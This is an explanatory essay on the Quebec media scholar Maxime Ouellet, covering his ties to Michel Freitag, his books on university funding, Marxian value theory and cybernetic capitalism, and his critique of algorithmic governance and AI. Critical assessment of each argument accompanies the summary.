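# Maxime Ouellet: career, books and critique of artificial intelligence

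## Ouellet's career and the circle around Michel Freitag

Maxime Ouellet is a professor at the École des médias, the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). He works on the political economy of communication, the study of who owns, funds and profits from media and communication technology, and how this affects society. He draws on Marx, the Frankfurt School and the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag, and argues that artificial intelligence grew out of corporate capitalism and is replacing political decision-making with automated control.

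### Posts, research groups and teaching

The author notes to Ouellet's articles do not include where he took his doctorate or the year UQAM appointed him. He was a professor at UQAM's École des médias by 2013, when the Quebec magazine *Relations* listed him in that post.

Ouellet's *Esquisse d'une approche culturelle de l'économie politique internationale* (2009), an outline of a "cultural approach" to the world economy, begins with a 1984 Apple advertisement. It shows the new Macintosh beside the works of Marx, Engels, Lenin, Trotsky and Mao, over a slogan to the effect that it was time a capitalist made a revolution. Ouellet argued that companies cannot introduce a new technology unless people already have a picture of the world in which it makes sense, and that advertising helps supply that picture. He took his main concept, the "imaginary", from the Greek-French philosopher Cornelius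 Castoriadis, who used it for the stock of shared images and meanings from which a society makes its institutions. Ouellet regards the symbolic side of capitalism as no less material than the factory, whereas orthodox Marxists had treated culture as a by-product of material production.

Around the same time he wrote a chapter on "cybernetic capitalism" for *Cultural Political Economy*, an academic collection published by Routledge. Cybernetics is the science of control through information and feedback that arose in the 1940s, and cybernetic capitalism is Ouellet's name for a capitalism that regulates society by those means. He was using the term well before he made AI his main subject. In a paper in the proceedings of a 2012 conference, which CRICIS hosts, he applied the cultural approach to his present field. He proposed a way past the divide between the political economy of communication,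 which is concerned with ownership and money, and cultural studies, which is concerned with meaning and audiences.

Ouellet belongs to two research groups. CRICIS is an interuniversity centre for research on communication, information and society, and GRISQ studies information and everyday surveillance. His author notes from 2021 list both groups and describe his research as covering the role of communication in the changes of contemporary capitalism and the ways algorithms regulate what people do.

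Ouellet did much of his work on data with others. He and his UQAM colleagues André Mondoux and Marc Ménard wrote a chapter on cybernetics and social control for CRICIS's 2017 collection on the digital transformation of culture and the media, which they offered as groundwork for a concept of Big Data. Mondoux and Ménard then edited a book on Big Data for the Presses de l'Université du Québec. The publisher lists Ouellet among the contributors, along with Mark Andrejevic and Jodi Dean, two well-known critics of digital media. The book's themes include how surveillance becomes ordinary and the "industrialisation" of symbolic mediations, a term from Freitag's sociology. GRISQ has since turned to newer systems, with the call for papers *Plateformes, IA générative et régulation algorithmique* (2025) for a conference in Montreal on 8 and 9 May 2025 about the power of large platform companies and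 generative AI over the news media.

Éric George's course plan *Technologies de communication et société* (2016) describes a doctoral seminar for students of UQAM, Concordia and the Université de Montréal, with four French universities joining by video link. On 24 February 2016, Ouellet, Mondoux, Ménard and Maude Bonenfant taught the session on Big Data, one of those held only in Montreal. George asked students to examine the assumptions and theory of knowledge behind each school of research on communication technology, as well as learn its results. His reading list includes Harold Innis, Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and a 2003 volume on communication and democracy. Ouellet still cites Freitag's essay in that volume, an attack on the new information technologies.

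### Freitag and the journal *Société*

Michel Freitag (1935–2009) was a Swiss-born sociologist who taught at UQAM. His main work, *Dialectique et société*, appeared in two volumes in 1986, in Quebec and Switzerland. The introductory essay *Michel Freitag ou la sociologie dans le monde* describes it as nearly impossible to find in bookshops, and counts only one earlier book of his from a French publisher, *Le naufrage de l'université* ("The Shipwreck of the University", 1995). Freitag's ideas spread mostly through the team he worked with, which published in its own journal, *Société*, and in the working papers of a Quebec study group on postmodernity. By "postmodernity" these writers mean the type of society that follows when modern political institutions lose their guiding role, not a style in art or philosophy.

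The sixth issue of *Société* dates from autumn 1989. Its twenty-sixth, *La sociologie de Michel Freitag* (2006), was devoted to the journal's leading thinker and included an interview with the French philosopher Marcel Gauchet and essays on ideology and on society as a totality. One contributor wrote of an "école de Montréal", a Montreal school, and asked whether it was a critical theory or only a theoretical criticism of "asociety". A successor, *Cahiers Société*, began in May 2019 under the Collectif Société. Its first issue, which Gendreau and Tranchant (2019) introduced, dealt with Castoriadis and the social sciences, an interest the journal shared with Ouellet, who had relied on Castoriadis's work ten years earlier.

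The circle is easiest to trace through its joint publications. Freitag and the economist and sociologist Éric Pineault edited a book on global capitalism in 1999. Jacques Mascotto wrote in it about the shift of sovereignty from the state to organisations, an idea Ouellet later used in his account of AI. A 2014 collection edited by Ouellet and the philosopher Éric Martin, his most frequent co-author, included an essay by Jean-François Filion comparing Freitag's sociology with a German current of Marxism. Ouellet has also contributed to the group's journal, *Cahiers Société*, as an author. His *La dialectique ou l'organisation* (2021), a 36-page article on the automation of knowledge, appeared in its third issue, whose theme was the postmodern "disorganisation" of societies. The article is not evidence that he has held an editorial post.

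### From totality to control

Ouellet takes from Freitag a way of defining what a society is, and therefore what it could lose, more than a set of findings. He lays this approach out most fully in *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021).

The starting point is totality, the idea that society is a whole that shapes particular practices and is shaped by them in return. Language is the easiest example. Nobody in particular made French, and its speakers find its words and rules already there. Yet French exists only because people keep speaking it, and their speech slowly changes it. Freitag thought of society in the same way. In his view, it is more than the sum of its individuals but does not exist apart from them. It consists of norms that are objective, in that each person meets them from outside, but they work only because people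 adopt them as their own.

Freitag used the term mediation for what connects a society as a whole with individual conduct and gives that conduct meaning. Ouellet distinguishes two layers of mediation. The symbolic layer consists above all of language, together with the culture it carries. The political and institutional layer rests on the symbolic one. People who share a language can argue about what their community should aim at, and modern societies built parliaments, courts and a public sphere in which to have that argument and turn its outcome into law. Because these institutions are somewhat removed from everyday dealings, a society can use them to examine itself and change its own rules. Freitag called this the "institutionalisation of the capacity to institutionalise" and considered it what was new about the modern world. A traditional community follows inherited customs, whereas a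 modern society has set procedures for making new institutions.

In *Baudrillard et la critique de l'économie politique* (2021), an essay on the French theorist of consumer society, Ouellet quotes Freitag's criticism of Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who held that "the medium is the message". Freitag answered that medium and message do not ordinarily merge. Two people in conversation use a common language to refer to a world they share. Medium and message merge only when the technique of communication is separated from that common ground, for instance when it becomes an industrial product that media owners control and everyone else must use to be heard. On this account, McLuhan noticed a real loss but mistook it for the nature of communication. The argument lets Ouellet connect Freitag's rather abstract sociology to the ordinary questions of political economy about who owns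 what.

Ouellet follows Freitag in distinguishing power from control. Power is the capacity to set a general norm that then guides particular conduct. It is a mediation, and people can debate it. Control is the capacity to act directly on conduct, without law or politics in between. In everyday use the words mean nearly the reverse, since "power" tends to suggest brute force and "control" mere management. In Freitag's scheme, power is more respectful than control because it works through people's ability to understand a rule.

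Ouellet draws on the French jurist Alain Supiot, for whom governance infers its norms from measurement instead of appealing to a law that stands above what people happen to do. Speed limits illustrate the difference. When a legislature debates and passes a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, the same rule applies to everyone. Drivers know the rule and can break it, contest a fine in court or campaign for a different limit. If a car instead caps its own speed according to its surroundings, the pedal stops responding and the driver has no rule to obey or dispute. If the manufacturer also resets the cap every few minutes from traffic data, it is deriving the norm from what drivers do instead of judging what they do by a norm set beforehand.

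The example also shows where power and control are hard to separate. A legislature that requires speed limiters in all new cars exercises power over manufacturers to control drivers. A speed bump also acts on conduct without persuading anybody, and it needs no computer. Control in Freitag's sense is therefore much older than cybernetics, and any real society mixes it with power. He and Ouellet need to show that control, once an auxiliary, is becoming the normal way in which a society keeps itself going. Freitag built his historical scheme around this shift. The second volume of *Dialectique et société* is subtitled "Culture, power, control", after the principle that dominates in each type of society: shared custom in traditional societies, law and political institutions in modern ones, and a stream of operational decisions in postmodern ones.

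Freitag described the end of that process as the "dissolution of society in the social". "Society" here means the totality, a whole that can set purposes for itself. "The social" means the many separate relations, problems and organisations that remain without that whole, each managed on its own terms, with no common norm over them. People still interact, perhaps more than ever, but they can no longer decide together on their shared purposes.

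Two further ideas explain how this could happen. One is Freitag's contrast between an institution and an organisation, which Ouellet and Martin (2018) use in *University Transformations and the New Knowledge Production Regime in Informational Capitalism*. An institution serves an ideal, as a university does when it exists to transmit culture. An organisation, such as a business corporation, brings individuals together to maximise efficiency and to expand. When universities or public services come to work like organisations, they lose the purpose by which they could be judged, though they may keep their names and buildings.

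The other idea, which Ouellet adds from Marx, is value, the abstract wealth that Marx measured by socially necessary labour time and distinguished from useful goods. Value coordinates people without their having to agree on anything. Investors move money towards higher returns, firms adjust and workers follow, without any assembly choosing the result. In *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, Ouellet argues that the spread of this kind of coordination tends to strip social relations of their symbols, norms and politics, until a self-reproducing system replaces society. He draws on Freitag to describe what is lost and on Marx for much of the explanation of why.

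### The charge of idealising modern institutions

Marx's and Freitag's ideas are hard to reconcile, and this leads to a serious objection. Marx, as Ouellet acknowledges, saw political institutions and ideologies as forms of alienation derived from the commodity, in which people's own creations confront them as alien powers. Freitag saw the same institutions as conditions of freedom. If Marx was right, defending the law against the algorithm means defending an older form of domination against a newer one.

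The "common norm" whose passing Freitag regretted may have been shared mainly by those who wrote it. Women in Quebec could not vote in provincial elections until 1940, however admirable the legislature in the speed-limit example sounds. The sociologists Pierre Bourdieu and Jean-Claude Passeron held that schools pass class positions from one generation to the next, despite their stated commitment to reason and merit. Even the Frankfurt School, on which Ouellet relies, gives him little support here. He quotes Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno to the effect that the categories in which a society thinks express its unity with domination, and not simply its solidarity.

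Ouellet and Martin answer the charge in their discussion of the university. They explain that they are comparing the present with an ideal type, a purified model of what the modern university was meant to be, and do not claim that any actual university lived up to it. Nor do they want to return to the mass university of the post-war decades, which bodies such as the OECD already regarded as a means of raising national output. Modern institutions were contradictory from the start, since they promised free discussion among equals while serving an economy of private interests. The contradiction was useful because students and scholars could hold a university to its ideal as long as it professed one. Critical theory works in the same way, by judging a society against the standards it proclaims. Ouellet and Martin object that the neoliberal university removes the contradiction by giving up the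 promise of free discussion among equals.

This is a good answer to the accusation of nostalgia, but an ideal type describes what an institution ought to have been, so it cannot show that the institution has declined. Yet Ouellet and Martin also write that the university "no longer" serves the democratic project, while conceding in a footnote that it may never have done so. To show decline, they need the more modest claim they make elsewhere in the article, that post-war universities had a relative autonomy from business and have since lost it. Historians can check that claim, and the evidence Ouellet and Martin assemble is mixed. Academic freedom mattered during the Cold War, but in the same period the Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford foundations paid for empirical social science, partly, according to Ouellet and Martin, to blunt its subversive potential.

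The same caution applies to power and control in general. A fair test would compare the law as police and courts actually apply it with the software as companies actually run it. Police do not stop all drivers equally, and a speed limiter might well treat them more evenly. Freitag's side of the argument still has one strong point. A driver whom the police single out can appeal to the law's guarantee of equal treatment, but someone who objects to the limiter has no such guarantee to invoke unless a legislature has created one.

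## The books on universities, value and cybernetic capitalism

### Tuition fees and the knowledge economy

Ouellet and Martin published *Université inc.* with the Montreal publisher Lux in 2011, as Quebec students were preparing to fight a rise in tuition fees. Jean Charest's Liberal government argued that universities lacked money and wanted to raise the annual fee by 75 per cent over five years, from $2,168 to $3,793. Students went on strike in February 2012. The Liberals lost the election that September, and the new Parti Québécois government cancelled the increase. According to *Peut-on réaliser la gratuité scolaire au Québec ?* (2022), a study by the left-leaning research institute IRIS, the cancellation was worth $4,257 before tax credits to a student finishing a bachelor's degree in spring 2022.

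Martin, a researcher at IRIS, wrote a brochure for the institute with Simon Tremblay-Pepin. *Faut-il vraiment augmenter les frais de scolarité ?* disputes eight arguments for the tuition increase. One was that Quebec's universities were badly underfunded. Another was that graduates earn more, so a student who borrows is making a profitable investment in "human capital", the economists' term for skills seen as an income-producing asset. *Université inc.*, whose subtitle refers to "myths" about fees and the knowledge economy, attacks the same idea. Ouellet and Martin argued that talk of human capital makes student debt look normal by raising the prospect of future earnings that may never arrive.

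The public dispute was largely about access. The Montreal Economic Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that only 28.8 per cent of young adults attended university in 2008–2009 in Quebec, where fees averaged $2,180, compared with 42.2 per cent in Nova Scotia, where fees averaged $5,877. The FEUQ, a federation of university students, answered with cases from Ontario. Between 1997 and 2000, when the province deregulated fees for professional degrees, the share of medical students at the University of Western Ontario whose parents earned less than $60,000 fell from 35.6 to 14.9 per cent. Neither comparison settles much, because medicine is an unusually expensive degree and Quebec students spend two years at a public college before a three-year degree, which lowers the proportion of young adults in university at any one time.

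Ouellet and Martin's main objection is that higher fees teach students to treat their education as a business decision. This objection does not depend on who was right about access. The institute was willing to pair higher fees with aid for the poorest students, which might have kept all of them enrolled, but the objection would still apply. Their argument is weakest on earnings. Graduates do earn more on average, and a defender of higher fees can ask why taxpayers who never went to university should cover most of the cost. Ouellet and Martin can reply that the average guarantees nothing to the individual borrower, who carries the risk, but that supports insuring borrowers as much as it supports abolishing fees.

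During the conflict, ASSÉ, the more militant of the student associations, cited the book in a statement arguing that higher fees would fall hardest on women, especially single mothers. Two Quebec journals published reviews of it. *La dérive entreprenariale universitaire* (Lacourse, 2012) appeared in the book-review supplement of *L'Action nationale*, and *En ces temps nouveaux de paralysie revendiquée* (Jalbert, 2013) appeared in the arts magazine *Spirale*.

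In a 2018 article, Ouellet and Martin turn from what students pay to what universities produce. They begin with the large corporation after the economic crisis of the 1970s. American firms sent manufacturing abroad and built up intangible assets, which are non-physical sources of expected income such as patents and brands. But shareholders wanted quick returns, and research is slow and risky. If universities did the research, the public could carry the risk while firms kept the profit through patents. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities to patent and sell the results of publicly funded research. A 1994 trade agreement, TRIPS, then extended strong intellectual property rules to much of the world. Patents also helped companies that were still losing money to list on the stock exchange, where pension funds, newly free to make risky investments, could buy their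 shares.

Ouellet and Martin trace the effects on individual professors. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which was trying to join the world's leading research universities, introduced a six-year trial period with two evaluations by an international committee, and reviewed salaries every three years. Staff who only taught were to leave or move to other duties by 2018. They also argue that a lender who collects repayments from a graduate's wages takes a share of that person's labour, on top of whatever the employer gains from it.

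This account covers more than the dispute over fees, and much of it can be checked. However, most of the evidence comes from the United States, Britain and the World Bank, and Ouellet and Martin infer a worldwide trend from it while admitting that countries differ. Quebec is a difficult case for their argument because the government there had to withdraw the policy.

### The theory of value

Écosociété presented *La tyrannie de la valeur* (2014), the collection that Ouellet edited with Martin, as an answer to a "crisis of anticapitalism". The 2008 crash had revived criticism of capitalism, but the contributors thought most of it, including that of the Occupy movements, was superficial. Ouellet and Martin turned to the "critique of value", a current of Marxism in which critics question the basic categories of capitalist life, such as labour and the commodity, before they consider how wealth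 is distributed between classes.

Ouellet explains the theory most fully in his chapter for Kane and George's *Où [en] est la critique en communication ?* (2013). He draws mainly on Moishe Postone, a historian at the University of Chicago who reread Marx's *Capital* as a theory of impersonal domination. Marx distinguished two sides of labour. Concrete labour is a particular activity that makes a useful thing, such as baking bread. Abstract labour is the same activity considered only as an amount of working time, which lets the baker obtain what other people have made. In earlier societies, custom or a lord largely determined who received what. Under capitalism, people depend on one another mainly by selling their labour or its products, so abstract labour takes over this role from custom and direct authority.

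Value measures this abstract side. It depends on how long a product normally takes to make with current methods, regardless of how long a particular firm takes. Suppose firms in some trade need 10 hours to make 100 units, and a new machine then lets them make 200 in the same time. Leaving aside the value of materials and machinery, the sums are as follows.

| Situation | Units made in 10 hours | Labour time each unit represents | Value of the firm's output |
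|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use the old method | 100 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| One firm has the new machine | 200 | about 6 minutes | about 20 hours |
| All firms have the new machine | 200 | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| One firm keeps the old method | 100 | 3 minutes | 5 hours |

The first firm to buy the machine gains a great deal, because the old method still sets the standard. Its rivals must follow, since anyone who keeps the old method ends up with half the value for the same day's work. Once they have all followed, the advantage is gone. Society has twice as many goods, but each firm's output is still worth 10 hours, so each must sell 200 units to get what 100 used to bring. The next machine starts the cycle again, a process Postone compared to a treadmill.

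Employers as a whole can still gain from it. If workers' food, clothing and housing take 5 hours of a 10-hour day to produce, the other 5 hours go to the employer. If productivity also doubles in the trades that supply these goods, the workers' share shrinks to 2.5 hours and the employer's grows to 7.5, even if workers live as before. Marx called this gain relative surplus value. Ouellet uses it to explain why capitalism needs ever faster communication, which lets goods sell sooner and the money return to production sooner.

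The same pressure produces the contradiction on which Ouellet and Martin build their 2018 article. Capital needs human labour as the source of value, yet competition pushes every firm to replace workers with machines. Ouellet and Martin cite a 2016 World Economic Forum forecast that technology would eliminate five million jobs within five years. Employment in the rich countries was still growing when the pandemic began in 2020, so the forecast was weak evidence, though Marx's argument does not depend on a particular date.

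Ouellet's other central term is fetishism, which Marx used for the way relations between people appear as relations between things. Ouellet sees it as closer to the form social life takes under capitalism than to a false belief that hides exploitation, which is how orthodox Marxists treated it. The owner of the slow firm in the last row of the table may understand that "the market" is only other people working faster, but still has to buy the machine or close.

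Ouellet concludes that if the compulsion comes from value itself, moving property from private owners to the state is not enough, because a state firm that measures its success in the same way will face the same pressure. Attacks on bankers are inadequate for a similar reason, and Postone also thought them dangerous. He argued that the Nazis had treated industry as solid and rooted, finance as abstract and rootless, and Jews as the embodiment of finance. Ouellet uses this analysis to warn against any criticism of capitalism that blames its abstract side on a particular group.

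An economist who rejects Marx could accept nearly all of the table. If cost replaces labour time, the firm with the cheaper method still undercuts the others until they copy it. The treadmill therefore supports Postone's description of competition but does not show that labour is the only source of value. That claim matters only for the larger prediction that a system which sheds workers undermines its own profits. Ouellet makes this prediction harder to test by writing that large firms now earn most of their profit from patents, brands and control over information. He and Martin take their definition of such assets from Shimshon Bichler and Jonathan Nitzan, political economists who reject the labour theory of value and regard capital as a measure of power.

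### Hayek, Apple and cybernetic capitalism

*La révolution culturelle du capital* (2016) connects this theory of value to culture and finance, a project Ouellet began in his 2009 article on the Macintosh. The article discusses both the advertisement that placed the computer among the works of Marx and Lenin and Apple's more famous film of the same year, in which an athlete throws a hammer at George Orwell's Big Brother. Ouellet read Big Brother as a state that hoards information, and the computer as the forces that would free that information. Bankers were making similar claims. In 1984 Walter Wriston, the head of Citicorp, declared that an "information standard" had replaced the gold standard, and that governments could no longer escape the market's judgement by devaluing their currencies or controlling the movement of capital.

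Ouellet applies Castoriadis's idea of the imaginary to the whole economy, which cannot work unless people can picture it. Nobody could sell labour by the hour until people learned to see human activity as a measurable quantity. Castoriadis declined to say whether capitalist culture had produced the calculating individual of economic theory or the other way round, since each fitted the other. A bank's slogan that "my money works for me" is part of the economy in this sense, because a pension system built on shares requires savers who think of money that way.

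Ouellet's best example is the Black-Scholes model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. It became available in 1973, the year an options market opened in Chicago. Traders used the formula to set prices, so a theory of the market became part of how the market worked. Its scientific air also helped make options trading respectable, though many people had seen it as gambling. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom Ouellet cites, found that option prices moved closer to the model during its first years. After the crash of 1987 they moved away again and stayed away, which suggests that ideas can help build an economy and still fail.

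Ouellet traces the new imaginary to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Economists had generally asked how to allocate scarce resources, but Hayek thought the harder problem was that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and nobody has all of it. In his example, when tin becomes scarce, its users need not know why. They see the price rise and use less, without instructions from a planner. On Ouellet's reading, Hayek had turned the market into a communication system in which prices carry signals, individuals process them, and government intervention looks like noise. Hayek also influenced the design of neural networks, a point Ouellet later takes up in his account of AI.

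Ouellet explained the thesis more plainly for a general public in *Cybercapitalisme et totalitarisme* (2015), a short piece in *Relations* written after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He argued that the totalitarian threat lay less in an all-powerful state, where commentators were looking for it, than in a market logic spreading through every part of society. He also denied that this market rests on free choice. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, he held that large firms invest too much in new technology to leave demand to chance, so they plan it through advertising, and personal data makes that planning more exact.

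This is hard to reconcile with the part about Hayek, whose market works because nobody plans it, whereas Galbraith's corporation does little but plan. The two accounts are compatible only if Hayek's is a justification and Galbraith's describes what happens, and Ouellet sometimes writes as though the justification described how markets work. The word "cybernetic" raises a related problem. A thermostat uses feedback to bring a room to a temperature somebody has chosen. An advertising platform that adjusts its messages to get more clicks also has a chosen goal, but a market in tin has feedback without one.

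### The quarrel with cultural studies

Ouellet argues that a left that celebrates communication, flexible identities and distrust of the state is in trouble, because capitalism now runs on the same things. He made this argument in 2009 and again in the 2016 book, then set it out at length in *De la New Left à la Fake Left* (2022), his history of cultural studies for *Cahiers Société*.

Ouellet admires the founders of the field, the British socialists Raymond Williams and E. P. Thompson, who rejected the idea that economic conditions mechanically produce culture. Williams studied culture as a whole way of life and counted unions and cooperatives among the achievements of the working class. Thompson showed how workers drew on old customs to resist working by the factory clock. Ouellet thinks the decline began with Stuart Hall, who led the research centre at Birmingham and shifted attention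 towards the media and youth subcultures. Hall explained Margaret Thatcher's success as "authoritarian populism". Ouellet objects that Hall overlooked what was new in her politics, the idea of the market as an information system, and with it the appeal of neoliberalism to progressives in technology and the arts.

American academics then combined Hall's work with that of French philosophers such as Michel Foucault. Ouellet complains that by the 1990s some of them saw attentive viewing of *Star Trek* as resistance to capitalism. He argues that they had come to agree with Hayek, since both distrust any claim to know society as a whole and prefer the partial, local knowledge of individuals. He also says that academics who attacked public television as elitist helped the governments that were deregulating broadcasting in the name of consumer choice. Ouellet calls the result a "Fake Left" that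 fights over words while leaving economic structures alone. He regards it as a counterpart of the American alt-right, because both have given up the idea of a common reality that people could argue about.

Cultural studies does share Hayek's premise that knowledge is limited, but that does not make its scholars his allies. Hayek inferred that governments should leave prices alone, while a scholar of race or gender may infer that governments should listen to people they have ignored. Ouellet offers no evidence that legislators or regulators used arguments from cultural studies, which his claim about deregulation requires. The chronology also weakens that claim, because Ronald Reagan's administration was loosening broadcasting rules in the early 1980s, before the field had spread widely in American universities. Ouellet relies heavily on general histories by critics of the movement, and he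 mostly portrays the campus activists of his own day as a type.

Ouellet has also become more critical of Foucault. In 2009 he considered Foucault's work and Marx's "relatively complementary" and used Foucault's to explain how capitalism shapes the individuals it needs, although he thought it left little room for emancipation. In 2022 he presented Foucault as the leading example of a one-sided attack on reason that he compared with fascist thought.

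### Martin Blais's review

Martin Blais, a professor of social communication at Saint Paul University in Ottawa, wrote the most searching response to the 2016 book. In *De la pertinence de la pensée marxiste*, Blais (2017) called the book extremely abstract and ambitious, and judged that it largely succeeded. He praised its coherence and inventiveness and compared its analytical force with that of Nicos Poulantzas, a leading Marxist theorist of the 1970s. He admitted that he enjoyed the attacks on a left that avoids conflict, though he saw no need to label all of its members unwitting neoliberals.

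Blais had three more serious complaints. He found that Ouellet used "fetishism", "cybernetics" and "dialectic" loosely and rather too often, although the whole argument depends on them. He thought the approach was holistic, meaning that it explains the parts of society by the whole, and therefore deterministic, even though Ouellet often called for dialectical thinking. He also thought that reflection and argument alone could produce only a coherent statement, not the scientific knowledge of society that Ouellet seemed to claim they could yield.

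Ouellet can partly answer criticism of his vocabulary. His 2013 chapter and 2022 article both explain fetishism clearly, and the piece in *Relations* defines cybernetics. But he still uses both terms loosely, applying "fetishism" to money, technology, discourse and conspiracy theories, and "cybernetic" to stock exchanges, business management and Facebook. His vaguest term is "dialectic", which usually means that individuals and society shape each other, a claim few sociologists would deny.

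The charge of determinism is harder to judge because Ouellet has written on both sides of it. In 2009 he stated that value limits what people can do without wholly determining it, and Castoriadis's concept of the imaginary presupposes that societies can invent new institutions. But in his 2013 chapter for Kane and George, he described capital as the real, non-human subject of modern history, developing blindly and beyond political control. The fate of the tuition increase supports the earlier statement, since students organised, an election followed and a government reversed the policy. Ouellet could answer that the universities went on competing for grants and patents, but he would then have to say what kind of political victory would count against his theory.

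Ouellet has no good answer to the third complaint. Much of his evidence consists of advertisements, executives' statements and other theorists' work, which he interprets skilfully but seldom tests against rival explanations. The 2018 article is a partial exception, because historians can establish what the Bayh-Dole Act changed. Their findings could confirm or undermine specific parts of his account, but they would not show that value governs society as a whole, and he has not said what evidence would show that.

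## How Ouellet explains AI and algorithmic governance

Ouellet's account of AI is more specific than his theory of value, and parts of it are easier to check. He set it out in 2021 in two articles that share many passages. In the journal *tic&société*, he explains how data comes to steer people's behavior, while his article in *Cahiers Société* goes further into philosophy and business history. In both, he argues that computer code is taking over functions that language and law used to serve.

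### How data comes to steer conduct

Ouellet uses the term "algorithmic governance" to mean steering people's conduct through automated predictions from data instead of through publicly debated law. It begins when companies and public bodies turn what people do into digital records. Algorithms then search these records for correlations, which can be used to predict behaviour without explaining it. A prediction about a person need not be based on that person's own past. Ouellet compares a social media profile to a financial derivative, whose price depends on other assets, because the platform assembles the profile from fragments of many other users' behaviour.

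The forecast then prompts an intervention, which may be an automatic decision or a "nudge". The economist Richard Thaler and the jurist Cass Sunstein use that word for presenting options in a way that makes people more likely to choose a particular one. Ouellet's example is a website designed to draw visitors to one link over another. He describes the whole process as cybernetic feedback, which implies, though he does not say so, that the software records people's responses and uses them as data for the next forecast.

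Suppose a city has 100 subsidised flats and 1,000 applicants. The council has passed a rule that families below a certain income qualify and that those who have waited longest come first. A family can work out its place on the list, appeal against a clerk's mistake or campaign for a different rule. Now suppose the city instead ranks applicants by the predicted chance that they will miss the rent, using software that compares each family with former tenants who had similar jobs, addresses and debts. A family that has never missed a payment may drop down the list because similar tenants missed theirs. The city can make the forecast without knowing why those tenants fell behind, so it has less reason to ask whether the rent was too high. It also can't check its forecasts for the families it rejects, because only the families it accepts build up a rent record.

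Ouellet thinks norms now follow from what people have done, as when the car reset its own speed cap from traffic data. The council's rule may be unjust, but applicants can compare their treatment with the rule and judge the rule against an idea of justice. Politics depends on that gap between norm and fact, and Ouellet thinks fitting a norm to each individual closes it. He is more cautious in *Logique algorithmique et reproduction sociétale* (2021), his introduction to the same issue of *tic&société*, where he asks whether a "state of fact" is replacing the rule of law.

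The caution is justified, because somebody at city hall had to decide that unpaid rent matters more than overcrowding. Officials set that norm before the software ranked anyone, and they could have chosen instead to predict which children's health would suffer most without a flat. Nudges also depend on a prior norm, since Thaler and Sunstein want planners to steer people towards choices that the planners already consider good. In these cases the norm is still there, in a technical specification that few people will read. This is a loss for public debate, but a council could repair much of it by voting on what the software should predict. Similarly, in Ouellet's own issue of the journal, Arnaud Claes and colleagues modelled recommendation systems meant to give users more varied media content, a goal they chose in advance.

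Philippe de Grosbois doubts that the control is as complete as Ouellet suggests. In *L'intelligence artificielle* (Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme, 2024), he quotes Ouellet's claim, made in his 2016 book, that algorithms destroy people's capacity to institute norms. De Grosbois thinks that critics who credit AI with such powers help the industry to sell it. The French national railway tested 19 video-surveillance programs between 2017 and 2021, and only nine performed better than 50 per cent. Of 104 alerts from a facial recognition system used by London's police, two were correct. AI has since improved too much for these figures to support a general claim that it does not work.

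De Grosbois has a better argument about the data. Some American judges consult a score for the risk of reoffending when they set bail. The score draws on police and court records, and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than their crime rates warrant. The discrimination here began with the people applying the law, which complicates Ouellet's contrast between a universal law and a calculated norm.

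### Ouellet's disagreement with Rouvroy

The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy had already described much of this process as "algorithmic governmentality". According to the definition Ouellet quotes in both articles, it uses raw data, including signals that mean nothing in themselves. It shapes in advance what people can do, whereas a law regulates what they do. It acts on them through alerts that trigger reflexes, without appealing to their understanding or will. In *Cahiers Société*, Ouellet applies this definition unchanged to "algorithmic governance", so he and Rouvroy agree on the mechanism and differ mainly in what they call it.

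"Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's term for ways of governing people by guiding how they conduct themselves. An employee who judges her own worth by her sales figures has adopted a market norm, so nobody needs to give her orders. Ouellet accepts that neoliberalism works like this and holds that digital technology has automated this way of governing. But he finds the term ambiguous, particularly because neoliberalism seems to have attracted Foucault. He prefers "governance", partly because it and "cybernetics" both come from the Greek word for a helmsman.

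Ouellet's history of the business corporation gives him a good reason to use the word "governance". He connects the corporation's rise with the shift from government to governance, and the word suggests the boardroom, where he thinks this way of ruling began. The etymology gives him less support, since "government" and "governmentality" share a root.

Yet Foucault's term draws attention to the choices people make in response to algorithms, which Ouellet's account tends to miss. David Myles and a colleague, whose article Ouellet summarises in his introduction, studied advice guides for users of the dating app Tinder. The guides tell people to adjust their behaviour so that the algorithm can read it, with different advice for men and women. A user who follows such a guide is guessing at a hidden rule and deciding how to act on the guess, which is closer to what Foucault had in mind than to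 a reflex.

### Simon's corporation and Hayek's market

Ouellet starts his history of AI with cybernetics, which grew up around American military research during and after the Second World War. Following the historian Steve Heims, he argues that cybernetics also offered Americans a politically safe alternative to Marxist social theory at a time when many of them thought Marxism dangerous. The first AI researchers found cybernetics too narrow because it described how a system's outputs varied with its inputs, and they wanted machines that could reason, learn and use language.

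One group wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, an approach called symbolic AI. Ouellet is struck that Herbert Simon, one of its founders, was also among the most influential theorists of management. Simon studied how people make decisions in organisations too complex for anyone to weigh every option, a condition he called bounded rationality. He also studied how computers could help them. Ouellet hypothesises that this work was a theoretical expression of the large, hierarchical corporation of the 1950s.

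Ouellet's best evidence is the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules. Frederick Taylor's scientific management had broken manual work into separate movements, and expert systems similarly broke the reasoning of accountants, lawyers and managers into rules. Companies lost interest partly because of the cost. The programs could not learn, so specialists had to rewrite the rules by hand whenever something changed.

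Neural networks avoid that expense because nobody has to write their rules. They consist of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections in response to examples. Ouellet associates them with self-organisation, the idea that order can arise without a central command. He finds the same idea in the management literature that praised flexible networks over hierarchies, and in the Silicon Valley culture that turned the computer from a symbol of alienation into one of freedom. He argues that AI changed along with corporations as they broke up into networks and then became platforms. A platform is a firm that acts as the intermediary between groups of users and controls the infrastructure they use to deal with one another. Ouellet notes that Siemens and the tractor maker John Deere have also reorganised themselves as platforms.

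Ouellet discusses Hayek because Hayek's market also coordinates scattered knowledge without a planner. Ouellet likens that market to an artificial intelligence with greater cognitive powers than any individual or political community. He does not think platforms provide the freedom from hierarchy that this comparison implies, because the company's algorithms do the coordinating.

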